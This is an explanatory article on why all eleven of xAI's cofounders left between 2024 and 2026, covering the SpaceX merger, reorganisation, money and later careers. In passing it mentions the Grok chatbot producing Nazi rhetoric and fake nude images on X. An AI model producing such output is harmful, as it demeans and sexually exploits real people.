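# The departure of xAI's founding team, 2024 to 2026

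## Who founded xAI and when each founder left

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in March 2023 with eleven engineers and researchers. It makes Grok, a chatbot that runs inside the social network X, and the family of models behind it. The first of the eleven cofounders left in April 2024 and the last on 27 March 2026, about three years after the company began. Musk is the only member of the founding team who remains.

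### What Musk said the company was for

Musk and Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, registered xAI in Nevada in March 2023, and Musk announced it on 12 July. *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023) reported that its stated mission was to "understand the true nature of the universe", and that Musk had signed a public call that March for a pause in training powerful AI models.

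Two days after the announcement, Musk explained the plan in a live audio talk on Twitter (now X). The company would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI at least as capable as a person. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, quoted Musk's view that the safest kind would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". He reasoned that a superintelligent AI whose main goal was to understand things would find humanity more interesting than its absence, and so would have a reason to keep people around. On this view, safety depends much more on the AI's goals than on anyone's ability to control it. Musk also thought AGI was inevitable and preferred taking part to watching. Kyle Kosic, one of the cofounders, gave another reason for a new company in the same talk. McBride and Metz (2023), in *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*,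 quoted him as saying that the biggest danger of AI was "monopolization by a couple of entities".

In keeping with these public aims, xAI began as a public-benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose founding documents also commit it to a public purpose. Nevada law calls this a benefit corporation. The Decoder compared the arrangement to the structures of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B* (2013) defines the purpose as "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", which the company must measure against an independent body's standard. Directors must consider how their decisions affect workers, customers, the community and the environment, and the company must send shareholders a yearly report on the benefit it has produced.

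In practice these duties are fairly weak. Directors need not rank any one interest above the others unless the company has said it will. They do not owe damages if the company fails to produce the benefit, and they have no duty to the members of the public it was meant to help. A company can also give up the status if two-thirds of the votes in every class of its shares approve. xAI had given it up by May 2024. Kosic had left by then, and the next cofounder did not leave until February 2025.

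### The eleven cofounders

The usual list of founders comes from the website that xAI put up in July 2023, which showed Musk and eleven other men. Job titles are a less reliable guide. *xAI org chart* (Beltran, 2023) lists who worked at the company that November, relying heavily on LinkedIn profiles, where some of the eleven described themselves as cofounders and others only as members of the technical staff. The chart omits Jimmy Ba and includes two employees, Fabio Aguilera-Convers and Xiao Sun, who were not founders.

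At least seven of the eleven had worked at Google or DeepMind, its London-based AI laboratory. Ba, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, was among the best known. He co-wrote the 2014 paper on Adam, a method for adjusting a neural network as it trains. Metz and McBride called the paper the most cited in artificial intelligence, with 95,460 citations at the time.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model, in which the model learns from a very large body of text. A reasoning team works on getting models to solve problems through intermediate steps. Macrohard was xAI's project to build AI agents that could do the work of a whole software company.

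| Cofounder | Before xAI | Role at xAI | Left | What the date rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | OpenAI | Infrastructure lead | April 2024 | His LinkedIn profile; OpenAI confirmed his return |
| Christian Szegedy | Google | AI researcher | February 2025 | Press reports |
| Igor Babuschkin | DeepMind, OpenAI | Chief engineer | August 2025 | His own announcement |
| Greg Yang | Microsoft | Mathematician | January 2026 | His own announcement, 20 January |
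| Tony (Yuhuai) Wu | Google | Led the reasoning team | February 2026 | His own announcement, 9 February |
| Jimmy Ba | University of Toronto | Led research and safety | February 2026 | His own announcement, 10 February |
| Toby Pohlen | Google DeepMind | Led Macrohard | February 2026 | Press reports; exact date uncertain |
| Guodong Zhang | DeepMind, University of Toronto | Oversaw image generation | March 2026 | His own announcement, 12 March |
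| Zihang Dai | Google | Member of technical staff | March 2026 | Press reports |
| Manuel Kroiss | Google, DeepMind | Led pretraining | March 2026 | Business Insider |
| Ross Nordeen | Tesla | Close deputy to Musk | March 2026 | Business Insider |

### The four exits before the merger

Later accounts often give the wrong date for Kosic's departure. Kosic's LinkedIn profile gave April 2024 as the month of leaving, but *One of the original employees at Elon Musk's xAI has left* (Mathews, 2024) first reported the departure on 28 June. OpenAI confirmed to Mathews that Kosic had rejoined. The two-month delay in reporting probably explains why articles from 2026 say "mid-2024", and why some give June. The departure was also not yet public when xAI announced a $6 billion funding round about a month after Kosic left. xAI's slide deck for prospective investors had featured Kosic prominently as a founding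 member.

Nolan (2026) makes a different error in *X-odus*, written on 11 February 2026. Nolan correctly counts five exits "within the past year" but includes Kosic's, which the same sentence dates to mid-2024. The five who left in that period were Szegedy, Babuschkin, Yang, Wu and Ba.

Szegedy left in February 2025, according to both Nolan and TechCrunch's *Nearly half of xAI's founding team has now left the company*. Both accounts were written a year later, so the month is reasonably safe but the day is unknown. Szegedy was the second cofounder to leave, but is sometimes taken for the first because The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) starts its timeline with Szegedy's exit and omits Kosic's.

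Babuschkin announced his exit in August 2025 and then started a venture capital firm. Yang announced his departure in a post on X on 20 January 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk's Startup After Lyme Diagnosis* (2026), Yang planned to stay on as an informal adviser, so "left" slightly overstates the change.

### The merger and the seven exits after it

On 2 February 2026 Musk announced that his rocket company SpaceX had acquired xAI (Berg, 2026, *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*). The stated aim was to launch data centers into space, and SpaceX was already planning to sell shares to the public. SpaceX later said in its prospectus that the deal was completed that day, according to Wealth Professional's *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing*. The seven remaining cofounders therefore worked for a SpaceX subsidiary from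 that date. SpaceX also acquired the social network X, which xAI had bought in March 2025.

SpaceX paid for xAI entirely in its own shares. According to The Next Web, the deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. xAI's valuation had been $24 billion at its May 2024 funding round and $80 billion when it bought X, so it rose about tenfold while the first four cofounders were leaving. The $250 billion figure deserves some caution because Musk ran both companies that agreed on it, and SpaceX shares did not yet trade on a stock exchange. Tesla, which Musk also ran, had invested $2 billion in xAI a few weeks earlier at a valuation of roughly $230 billion.

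Wu announced his exit on Monday 9 February, a week after the merger, and Ba followed the next day. The Next Web dates Wu's post to 10 February, which doesn't change the order.

Pohlen's departure date is the least certain of the eleven. On 16 March, Fortune (2026), citing Business Insider, reported that nine of the eleven cofounders had left, two in the previous week and two in February. Adding the four who left before the merger makes eight, and the ninth is Pohlen, whom Fortune also listed as gone. He must have left after 11 February, when Nolan counted six exits without him, and before mid-March. Vucense, a small website and not a strong source, says late February, which fits. February is the most likely month, but better evidence could move the date to early March.

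Zhang announced on 12 March that he had left, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). Business Insider reported that Dai left at about the same time.

Business Insider reported the departures of the last two founders, Kroiss and Nordeen. In late March it reported that Kroiss had told people he was leaving, which establishes the month but not his last day of work. It then reported that Nordeen had left on Friday 27 March. Nordeen made no announcement. Kay (2026) wrote in *The cofounder shakeup at xAI is vintage Elon Musk* that Nordeen abruptly lost access to the company's systems and disappeared from a group chat that Musk shared with hundreds of engineers. Nordeen later posted a photograph of a hiking trail with the caption "Touching some grass."

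The report of the two exits comes from a single outlet, but it is quite reliable because other coverage supports it. Asia Business Daily's *All 11 xAI Co-Founders Leave Company After Three Years* noted that the badge marking Nordeen as an xAI employee had disappeared from his X profile. Wayt's *The SpaceXAI Exodus*, published later in the technology publication The Information, also reported that every cofounder except Musk had left. The circumstances are less certain. Kay describes an abrupt loss of access, which could follow either a dismissal or a resignation at a company that closes accounts quickly.

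All eleven founders who left did so while the company was still called xAI. It became SpaceXAI in July 2026 and SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, in October 2026.

### Why the counts disagree

Most of the confusion over whether xAI had eleven or twelve founders comes from whether reports count Musk as the twelfth. Both counts fairly describe the team on the 2023 website, but they give different fractions for the share of founders who had left, and headlines in February 2026 used those fractions.

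TechCrunch's "nearly half" meant five of the twelve founders, counted after Wu's announcement and before Ba's. That count was out of date within a day. Reuters' *xAI Co-Founders Tony Wu, Jimmy Ba Join Exodus* (2026) then reported that half of the twelve had left, and specified that the twelve included Musk. The count is correct, but including Musk is a slightly odd way to measure an exodus because he is the owner. Of the eleven founders he had recruited, six had left, which was already more than half. By mid-March, Business Insider was counting nine of eleven. That figure differs from Reuters' six of twelve both because three more founders had left and because it excludes Musk.

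Some reports give a third number, eight. Asia Business Daily correctly reported that all eleven had left, eight of them since January 2026. The eight are Yang, Wu, Ba, Pohlen, Zhang, Dai, Kroiss and Nordeen; the other three had left earlier. Telecom Live's *xAI final co-founder Ross Nordeen departs* mistakenly reported the loss of "all eight original co-founders", although the same article describes Nordeen as one of eleven key members from 2023.

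Three cofounders left in xAI's first 33 months. The other eight left in under ten weeks, between 20 January and 27 March 2026, seven of them after the merger. Journalists and commentators have read this as evidence about Musk's management, xAI's technical progress and its attention to safety. The dates are compatible with any of these readings, and with several more mundane ones.

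## What the founders said and what they did next

Few of the eleven cofounders publicly explained why they were leaving. Babuschkin wrote a long farewell, Wu and Ba wrote short ones, and Yang gave a medical reason. None of them criticised xAI's safety record in the statements that the press quoted, and Babuschkin, Wu and Ba wrote warmly about Musk or the company. Their later careers are probably better evidence of what they cared about, because founding a company or taking a job requires much more commitment than writing a post on X.

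### Babuschkin's farewell

On 13 August 2025 Babuschkin announced on X that he had just finished his last day at xAI. According to SiliconANGLE's *Igor Babuschkin, co-founder of Elon Musk’s xAI, is leaving the company* (2025), he recalled talking with Musk "for hours about AI and what the future might hold" when they first met. Both felt that the world needed an AI company with a different mission. He also credited Musk with warning about powerful AI for years. Musk replied with thanks, adding, "We wouldn't be here without you."

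Part of the post described Babuschkin's work at xAI, where he created "many of the foundational tools" used to launch and manage training runs, according to Verdict, and later oversaw engineering across infrastructure, product and applied AI. He was also proud of the company's supercomputer in Memphis, which he said the team had built in 120 days through intense effort and team spirit.

The reason he gave for leaving was a dinner with Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 call for a pause in AI training that Musk had signed. The fullest account is in The Decoder's *A conversation with Max Tegmark inspired AI co-founder Igor Babuschkin shift*. Tegmark showed Babuschkin a photograph of his two young sons and asked how to design AI so that future generations could grow up safely. Babuschkin wrote that the meeting had affected him deeply. He said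 he would start an investment firm, Babuschkin Ventures, and ended on an optimistic note: "The singularity is near, but humanity's future is bright!" (The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI progress becomes too fast for people to follow.)

Press summaries made Babuschkin's firm sound more specialised than it was. Verdict described it as an investment firm dedicated to AI safety research. In *AI Safety & Entrepreneurship*, an online directory of funders and startups, the firm says that it "supports AI safety research" and also backs startups in AI and agentic systems (AI that carries out long tasks on its own) that help humanity and uncover the mysteries of the universe. The second aim is close to xAI's original mission and could cover almost any ambitious AI company. Babuschkin was therefore planning from the beginning to fund more AI development as well as safety research.

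Babuschkin did not connect his exit with Grok, although he left about a month after the chatbot had produced Nazi rhetoric on X. The Decoder noted this but guessed from the timing that internal tensions and ethical concerns "may have played a role". Six months later, it reasoned the other way in *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026), judging that Wu's exit probably had nothing to do with the latest scandal, over fake nude images, because Wu had thanked Musk for his support. Babuschkin's farewell had been just as friendly. The timing of an exit and a polite farewell are not enough to show why a founder left.

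### The farewells of early 2026

Yang left in January for health reasons, after a diagnosis of Lyme disease.

In a brief announcement in February, Wu wrote, "I resigned from xAI today," and said he would miss the people, the "warrooms" and the battles they had fought together, Memphis Flyer reported. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Can’t Stop Bleeding Cofounders* quoted his only hint of a reason: "a small team armed with AIs can move mountains and redefine what's possible." If Wu believed this, a large company had become a less attractive place to work, whatever he thought of xAI. The remark is a little pointed because xAI was by then part of SpaceX, but the view is also common among people who start companies.

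Ba's farewell came a day later and is harder to interpret. According to Nolan, he thanked Musk and promised to remain "a friend of the team". He described xAI's mission as moving humanity up the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they can use. He predicted that "recursive self improvement loops", in which each generation of AI systems helps build a better one, would "likely go live" within twelve months. He called 2026 "likely the busiest (and most consequential) year for the future of our species" and said it was time to "recalibrate my gradient on the big picture". In training a neural network, the gradient is used to work out which way to adjust it, so he seems to have meant that he wanted to rethink his direction.

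Ba had led safety as well as research at xAI, so his forecast matters more than a typical prediction on X. Recursive self-improvement is among the developments safety researchers worry about most, because the systems could change faster than people can test them. Ba expected it within a year, yet left the job of preparing for it. He may have been alarmed, or he may have wanted to work on it elsewhere, and his post is consistent with both. He wrote about the coming year with excitement, and the passages the press quoted contain nothing about whether xAI was ready for it.

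Wu's and Ba's departures may also not be independent. Ba supervised Wu's doctorate at the University of Toronto, according to Free Press Journal's *xAI Co-Founder Tony Yuhuai Wu Reportedly Buys ₹670 Crore California Mansion* (2026). After working together for that long, they could easily have discussed leaving, and one's decision could have prompted the other's.

Most of the others said much less publicly. Nordeen posted only his hiking photograph. Fortune reported that Pohlen left only weeks after taking charge of Macrohard, which suggests that either he or Musk changed his mind about the appointment.

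### Why friendly farewells are weak evidence

Departing founders have several reasons to be polite, one of which is money. They usually hold shares in their company, and public criticism can lower the value of those shares. After the merger, founders who still held xAI stock also had an interest in SpaceX's planned share sale going well.

The founders may also have stayed silent for legal reasons. Departing employees often sign confidentiality agreements, some of which also forbid them to disparage the company. None of the coverage of the farewells reports such a term for any of the eleven. Their silence is consistent with such terms but does not show that xAI imposed them.

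Departing founders also have reason to preserve goodwill. A founder who wants to raise money or hire engineers relies partly on his record at xAI, so he has little to gain from arguing that the company was badly run or careless. He may also want to recruit former colleagues or do business with Musk's other companies. Babuschkin, Wu and Ba all posted their farewells on X, which Musk controls.

For these reasons, a founder with serious worries about safety and a founder with none would probably write much the same farewell, so a friendly post should be very weak evidence of which kind of founder wrote it. A critical post would be much stronger evidence, because the writer would lose something by publishing it. Babuschkin's account of the Tegmark dinner is stronger evidence than a friendly post but weaker than a critical one. He didn't have to mention safety to be polite, so he probably did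 care about it, but he could raise the subject in this form without criticising anyone.

Babuschkin gave a later interview in August 2026, which General Catalyst's *Own Your AI Experience* (2026) presents in edited form. He did not criticise xAI, and said the company had done "some really powerful work with Grok on coding and advanced reasoning". He also said he had come to see a problem with big AI companies owning and controlling the technology, which could apply to xAI, though he did not single it out.

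The setting did not invite criticism. The interviewer was Hemant Taneja of General Catalyst, an investment firm that had just co-led a $1.1 billion funding round for Babuschkin's new company. Taneja did not ask why Babuschkin had left xAI or how the company handled safety. Former staff who were not founders have been less reserved. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that one engineer sued the company in June 2026.

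### River AI and the claim that Babuschkin left for safety

By the summer of 2026, Babuschkin was running a new company, River AI. Axios reported that General Catalyst and AMP PBC led its funding and that Nvidia, AMD Ventures, Y Combinator and Temasek also invested.

River lets customers train AI models for themselves. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Leading AI companies usually keep the weights of their best models private and charge customers for each use. River works with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Its first product, the River API, lets developers train such a model further on their own data. According to SiliconANGLE's *Personalized AI startup River AI raises $1.1B from consortium backed by Nvidia* (2026), the API uses a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA adds a small number of new parameters to the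 model and trains only those, which takes far less computing power than retraining the whole model. River also plans to design its own chip.

Babuschkin's longer-term aim is a personal AI that keeps learning from its user. If someone told it to be less formal, for example, it would update its weights so that the change lasted. He told Taneja that this is "not really possible today" but that the right research could achieve it. In a blog post that SiliconANGLE quoted, he wrote of this goal, "It is yours, not rented, and you have real control over it."

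Safety hardly comes up in the General Catalyst interview. Babuschkin did not mention safety research, and neither he nor Taneja mentioned Babuschkin Ventures. Babuschkin came closest to discussing safety when he said that someone could hide unwanted behaviours in the weights of an open model, which he gave as one reason for the United States to build better open models than China's. His main concern was who controls AI. He said he had always wanted diversity in the field, and that "it can't be one large company that controls everything".

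Whether River's work counts as safety work depends on which danger seems most serious. Someone who mainly fears that a few companies will hold all the power could reasonably see it as a contribution. Someone who mainly fears misuse or uncontrollable AI would be more worried, because users can train the safeguards out of an open-weight model and its developer cannot recall the copies. Babuschkin's own forecast also weakens the argument that River would spread power more widely. He could imagine superintelligent systems staying closed to all but governments and large corporations, while everyone else uses open models. In that case River would spread useful AI widely, but a few institutions would still control the most powerful systems.

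Babuschkin's fund is harder to assess. Neither the SiliconANGLE nor the Axios report on River mentions it, and coverage of his departure names no company or research project it has backed. A private fund doesn't have to disclose its investments, and he may have made grants without announcing them. Still, a year after his farewell, his public work was building and financing an AI company.

SiliconANGLE and other outlets ran headlines saying that Babuschkin was leaving "to focus on AI safety". This was a fair summary of what he said in August 2025, but it doesn't describe what he has visibly done since very well. He may have been sincere and then found a project that interested him more. The headlines would be much more accurate if Babuschkin Ventures turned out to have paid for substantial safety research.

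### Epochal and the other careers

Zhang, Dai and Kroiss founded a company called Epochal, which they announced on 24 November 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future*). Zhang put in $100 million of his own money, according to Bloomberg, and the company has named no other investors.

Epochal wants to build AI that forecasts events. One difficulty with practising on past events, such as elections, is that the AI can look up the results or may already have learned them in training. Epochal's first product, Time Portal, addresses the first problem by showing AI agents the web as it stood at a chosen moment in the past 30 years, using an archive of more than a trillion pages. The agent works inside a computer whose clock, software and downloads match that date, so that it cannot tell the date is simulated.

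The company tested this by running forecasting agents on 347 live questions from Kalshi and Polymarket, prediction markets where people bet on future events. Weeks later it reran the same questions through Time Portal. The two sets of forecasts had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is good evidence that the archive is a faithful substitute for the live web, at least for the recent past. The correlation doesn't show whether the forecasts were accurate, because an agent that made the same errors both times would also produce a high correlation.

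Constantin does not describe Epochal as a safety project, although better forecasts could be useful for safety work. Three people who left xAI in the same month were in business together at Epochal about eight months later. They may have planned the company before they left, which would make the last wave of exits partly a group decision. They could equally have come up with the idea afterwards.

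Kosic went back to OpenAI in 2024, within a year of warning about monopolization, although OpenAI was presumably one of the companies he had in mind. His case suggests that public statements can be a poor guide to motives. In 2026 he moved to Project Prometheus, a startup that Jeff Bezos founded to apply AI to the physical world, including industry.

Szegedy reportedly joined a startup called Morph and later worked on machine-checked mathematics, in which software verifies every step of a proof. The evidence for this is weaker than for Kosic's moves.

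Wu does not appear to have announced a company, despite his remark about small teams. In August 2026 the Free Press Journal, following the South China Morning Post, reported that he had bought an estate in Hillsborough, California, for about $70 million. Wu had not confirmed the purchase, and the article named no new employer. Ba does not seem to have announced a new job either. It is unclear what Pohlen, Yang and Nordeen have done since leaving.

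Four of the eleven founded new AI companies (Babuschkin at River, and Zhang, Dai and Kroiss at Epochal), and Kosic returned to a direct rival. Szegedy probably belongs with those who joined or built startups. None of these six has publicly made AI safety their main occupation, though Babuschkin's fund comes closest. The other five could still change this pattern, especially Ba, who led safety at xAI.

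This pattern fits ambition better than a walkout over safety. Most of the founders whose later work is known went on to build AI, and several had the money or reputation to do it on their own terms. But safety may still have played a part. An engineer who thought xAI was careless might well leave to start a company where he could set the rules, and from the outside that would look much like ordinary ambition.

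## Pressure, reorganisation and money as explanations

In February 2026 Musk publicly explained the departures as a normal result of growth, but in March he said that xAI needed rebuilding, which does not fit very well with his earlier explanation. Reporters, relying mostly on unnamed insiders, described heavy pressure to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Money probably mattered too, because the merger made the founders' shares much easier to value and, soon, to sell.

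### Musk's account

On 11 February, the day after Ba announced his exit, Musk told a meeting of all xAI staff that he was dividing the company into four areas. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) listed them as Grok's chatbot and voice product, coding, the Imagine video product, and Macrohard. Musk said xAI had grown large enough to need a new structure, and that some people were "better suited for the early stages of a company", as quoted in Briefly's *3 takeaways from Elon Musk's xAI all-hands*.

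In a blunter remark that week, he said the reorganisation "unfortunately required parting ways with some people", which TechCrunch's *xAI lays out interplanetary ambitions in public all-hands* interpreted as a reference to layoffs. This differs from his other remark because people who dislike working at a larger company may leave by choice, but a company that "parts ways" with someone has usually dismissed them. "Some people" could mean Wu and Ba, or only engineers below them.

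The order of events also slightly weakens Musk's explanation, because Wu and Ba had both resigned before he announced the reorganisation. If it caused their exits, he must have decided on it and told them before they resigned. That is plausible, since few companies draw up a new structure overnight, but the only evidence for it is his word. Newser's *Musk Responds to a Mass Exodus at xAI* quoted another TechCrunch comment, that his remarks "seem designed to control the narrative".

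The later departures are a bigger problem for the idea that Musk was sorting people by the stage of company that suited them. Five founders were still at xAI on the day of the meeting, and Pohlen was in charge of Macrohard, one of the four new areas. All five left within 44 days. If the idea were right, these were presumably the people Musk thought would suit the next stage.

On 12 March Musk gave the other explanation, writing on X that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. He compared the rebuilding to an earlier process at Tesla, according to *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He also apologised to talented people xAI had turned down and said he and a colleague were going back through old applications.

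The March statement is fairly credible as a judgement on xAI's products, because making it was against Musk's interests. SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Tesla shareholders were suing him over Tesla's investment in xAI. According to The Next Web, the admission strengthened their case. The statement is weaker as an explanation of the exits, because Musk had run xAI from the beginning and was at least partly responsible if it was built badly.

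### Which exits may have been dismissals

Zhang's case is the clearest. The Financial Times reported that he told colleagues he was leaving after Musk had relieved him of his main duties. This is second-hand, but it describes what Zhang himself said. Although he formally resigned, the decision was in practice largely Musk's.

There is only weak evidence that three others were dismissed. Nordeen abruptly lost access to the company's systems. Colleagues reportedly took over parts of Ba's job, which would be a demotion if it happened before he decided to leave and an ordinary handover if it happened afterwards. Pohlen left 16 days after taking over Macrohard, according to Futurism's *Back to One*. If he took over on the day of the February meeting, he left on about 27 February, which supports the late-February date for his exit. After so short a time, a disagreement with Musk seems more likely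 than a gradual change of mind.

There is little sign that Musk pushed out the other three founders who left after the merger. Wu wrote that he had resigned, and Kroiss told people that he was leaving. Only the date of Dai's exit is known. Musk's phrase about parting ways is therefore probably true of one founder and possibly true of four, but it describes the whole group poorly.

### Pressure over Grok and Macrohard

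Most of what is known about the pressure inside xAI comes from anonymous sources. The Financial Times reported that Ba resigned after tension in the technical team over demands to improve the models. Reuters relayed the report on 10 February and got no immediate reply when it asked Ba about it. Nolan cited another Financial Times report, which said that xAI's "companions" (chatbot characters that users talk to for company) were used less than Musk had expected, and that this frustrated him.

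Theo Wayt of The Information reported Musk's dissatisfaction with Grok a week before Wu and Ba left. Afterwards, Wayt wrote that he expected more senior people to follow, and five more founders left in the next seven weeks. Wayt based his forecast on the pressure over Grok and made it before those five departures, so his explanation deserves more weight than the many that writers offered once everyone had gone.

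By March the main worry was coding, where xAI was competing with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and edit software on a user's instructions. According to The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again*, xAI staff told the Financial Times that Grok trailed both, and Musk said at a conference that "Grok is currently behind in coding". Executives from Tesla and SpaceX reportedly came in to review teams and identify weak performers. People familiar with the company blamed the departures on burnout and Musk's management style.

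One former employee, the researcher Vahid Kazemi, told NBC under his own name that he had quit just before the merger. According to Newser, he complained of 12-hour days and said that the big AI laboratories were all "building the exact same thing". He also suggested that the merger made some colleagues reconsider, since a small AI company can grow faster than "a trillion-dollar space company". Wu made a similar remark about small teams. But Kazemi was not a founder and left before the reviews began, so he cannot confirm what happened to Ba or Zhang.

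Named and unnamed sources agree that xAI staff worked very long hours and that the company's coding tools were behind. Musk confirmed the weakness in coding. Only anonymous sources connect the pressure to a particular founder's exit.

It is harder to tell why xAI paused Macrohard. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in mid-March that the pause had come in the preceding days, and treated the loss of talent as the cause. This is reasonable, since Pohlen, who led the project, left before the pause. But a project leader usually hears of trouble before the press does, and Pohlen may have left because he saw the pause coming. The pause may also have been partly a change of ownership. eWeek's *Elon Musk Rebuilding xAI Amid High Employee Turnover, Founder Departures* reported that Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, moved over to fill a gap, and Musk said that he was combining the two companies'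 work on AI agents.

### The eight weeks after the merger

Seven of the eleven founders left between 9 February and 27 March, all within eight weeks of the merger. Departures had been much rarer before the merger, when the eleven had worked a combined total of about 344 months at xAI and four had left, or one for every 86 months. The remaining seven could have worked at most 12 more months between them by 27 March. At the earlier rate, roughly 0.14 departures would be expected in that period.

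The exits may not have been independent. But even if Wu and Ba's exits count as one decision, and those of the three Epochal founders as another, there were still four decisions. The expected number at the old rate is far less than one, so something changed for all of these people at about the same time.

The merger is the obvious candidate explanation. It made xAI part of a much larger company, Musk reorganised xAI within days, and managers from his other companies arrived to judge the founders' work. A founder who had accepted long hours at a startup he helped create might well be unwilling to work them at a subsidiary.

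SpaceX's takeover of xAI also changed what the founders owned. SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), the amended filing for its share sale, states that SpaceX had taken over xAI's employee share plans. Staff with a claim on a private company with heavy losses now had one on SpaceX, which had a profitable satellite-internet business and planned to list within months. Startups commonly let founders earn their shares over about four years. On those terms, a founder who began in the spring of 2023 would have earned roughly three-quarters of his shares by the spring of 2026 and could have left without losing them.

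One weakness of the share explanation is that a coming stock market listing is normally a reason to stay, since anyone who leaves early gives up shares they have not yet earned. A founder who cared only about money would probably have waited. The merger helps explain how the founders could afford to leave in February and March, but it is a weaker explanation of why they wanted to.

A gradual loss of faith in xAI, over its treatment of staff or its attention to safety, fits the dates less well. Founders who left for that reason would probably have done so at different times. The four exits before the merger fit this pattern, with gaps of five to ten months, although Yang left for his health. The seven later exits do not fit it, because they all came within eight weeks.

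Even so, the dates cannot rule out dissent. A founder who has been unhappy for a year may wait until his shares have a definite value, then leave in the same week as a colleague who was happy until the reorganisation. The merger also came during the scandal over Grok's fake nude images, as eWeek pointed out when it listed the exits of Yang, Wu and Ba. The dates are good evidence of what triggered the exits but much weaker evidence of how the founders had felt beforehand. They also cannot distinguish the effect of the reorganisation from that of money, because both arrived with the merger.

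### Founders at other AI companies

Many AI companies lose founders, so xAI's record should be compared with theirs at similar ages. OpenAI announced eleven founders in December 2015, including Musk and Sam Altman. At least three (Andrej Karpathy, Durk Kingma and Musk) had left within three years, and eight had left by the end of August 2024, when the company was nearly nine years old. Anthropic started in 2021 with seven founders, and all seven were still there in early 2026. Thinking Machines Lab, which the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati launched in February 2025 with five cofounders, lost at least three of the six within a year. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz went to OpenAI.

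xAI lost all eleven in about three years. This is much worse than OpenAI at the same age and the opposite of Anthropic. Thinking Machines is the closest match, and Musk had nothing to do with it. Four companies are too few for firm conclusions, and Anthropic's founders may be a special case, because they had already left OpenAI together and so had chosen one another. But the comparison does show that Musk's management is not needed for a young AI company to lose half its founders quickly. Losing every one is rarer. Nolan's judgement in February, with only six gone, was already that high turnover was common in AI but that the scale at xAI was unusual.

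The Next Web made the strongest case against Musk's management. It argued that the founders cannot have left for lack of money or equipment, since xAI had a $250 billion valuation, SpaceX's resources and one of the world's largest computing clusters, so the problem must have been organisational. It said that Musk's fast pace and tolerance for risk had worked very well for building rockets and cars but suited research less, because the best researchers dislike instability and have other options. It saw the same pattern at Twitter, which lost about 80 per cent of its staff within months of Musk's purchase, and at Tesla, which steadily lost senior staff.

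The Next Web infers too much about the founders' motives from xAI's wealth. A rich company can still lose people to a better offer, and The Next Web itself reported that Meta had offered leading researchers up to $300 million over four years. Investors were also unusually willing to fund researchers who wanted to start their own companies, as Babuschkin's funding for River shows. The comparison with Twitter is also weak, because there Musk was cutting the staff of a company he had just bought.

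The founders' later careers, as far as they are known, support only part of this reply. Kosic went to a direct rival in 2024, but none of the seven who left after the merger has publicly taken a job at one of the big laboratories, and three of them started a company. If the market drew them away, it did so mostly by giving them the money to work independently. Demand for researchers made it easy to leave any AI company in 2026, yet Anthropic's founders stayed. Demand therefore does not explain why everyone left xAI, and The Next Web is probably right that the cause lay inside the company.

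### The stock offering

In February Nolan warned that further departures could complicate SpaceX's plan to go public, which Musk reportedly wanted to do as early as June, and could "spook potential investors". The departures continued, but they did not delay the offering or visibly harm it. SpaceX listed on 12 June at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion. The offering raised $75 billion and made Musk the world's first trillionaire, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

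This is a weak test of how much the founders mattered to xAI, because investors were buying much more than an AI company and could have wanted the shares even if they thought xAI was in disarray. SpaceX reported that its satellite-internet segment earned $4.4 billion from operations in 2025, while its AI segment lost $6.4 billion. In the first quarter of 2026, when most of the founders left, the AI segment lost another $2.5 billion and accounted for $7.7 billion of the group's $10.1 billion in capital spending.

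Four days after the listing, SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that SpaceX's filing had left out the cofounders' exits and Musk's statement about rebuilding xAI. The group owned no SpaceX shares and had criticised the company's governance before. Its complaint was partly fair. SpaceX had warned investors that "continued turnover" might hurt morale in its AI business and that a tight labor market had made it harder to recruit engineers there. That was a rather mild warning, given that the business had just lost its entire founding team. But the exits had been in the news for months, so few investors can have been unaware of them.

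The group also thought SpaceX should have considered an impairment test, a check on whether assets have lost so much value that the company must write them down. This part of the complaint is less convincing, because most of xAI's $250 billion price was never on SpaceX's balance sheet to be written down. Musk controlled both companies, so SpaceX accounted for the merger as a combination under common control, in which the buyer normally keeps the assets at their old book values. SpaceX's total assets on 31 March, including xAI's, were $102 billion.

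### Staff losses and Grok's later record

The founders were a small part of the staff xAI lost. Nolan counted at least six other researchers who had left in the weeks before 11 February, and noted that xAI had lost its general counsel, chief financial officer and head of product engineering over the previous year. By mid-March about a dozen senior engineers had also left, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, and by May the total was more than 50 researchers and engineers. eWeek attributed the turnover to extreme workloads, a requirement to work in the office and lucrative offers from rivals. These causes could also apply to founders, but a founder's stake gives them more reason to stay than a salaried engineer has.

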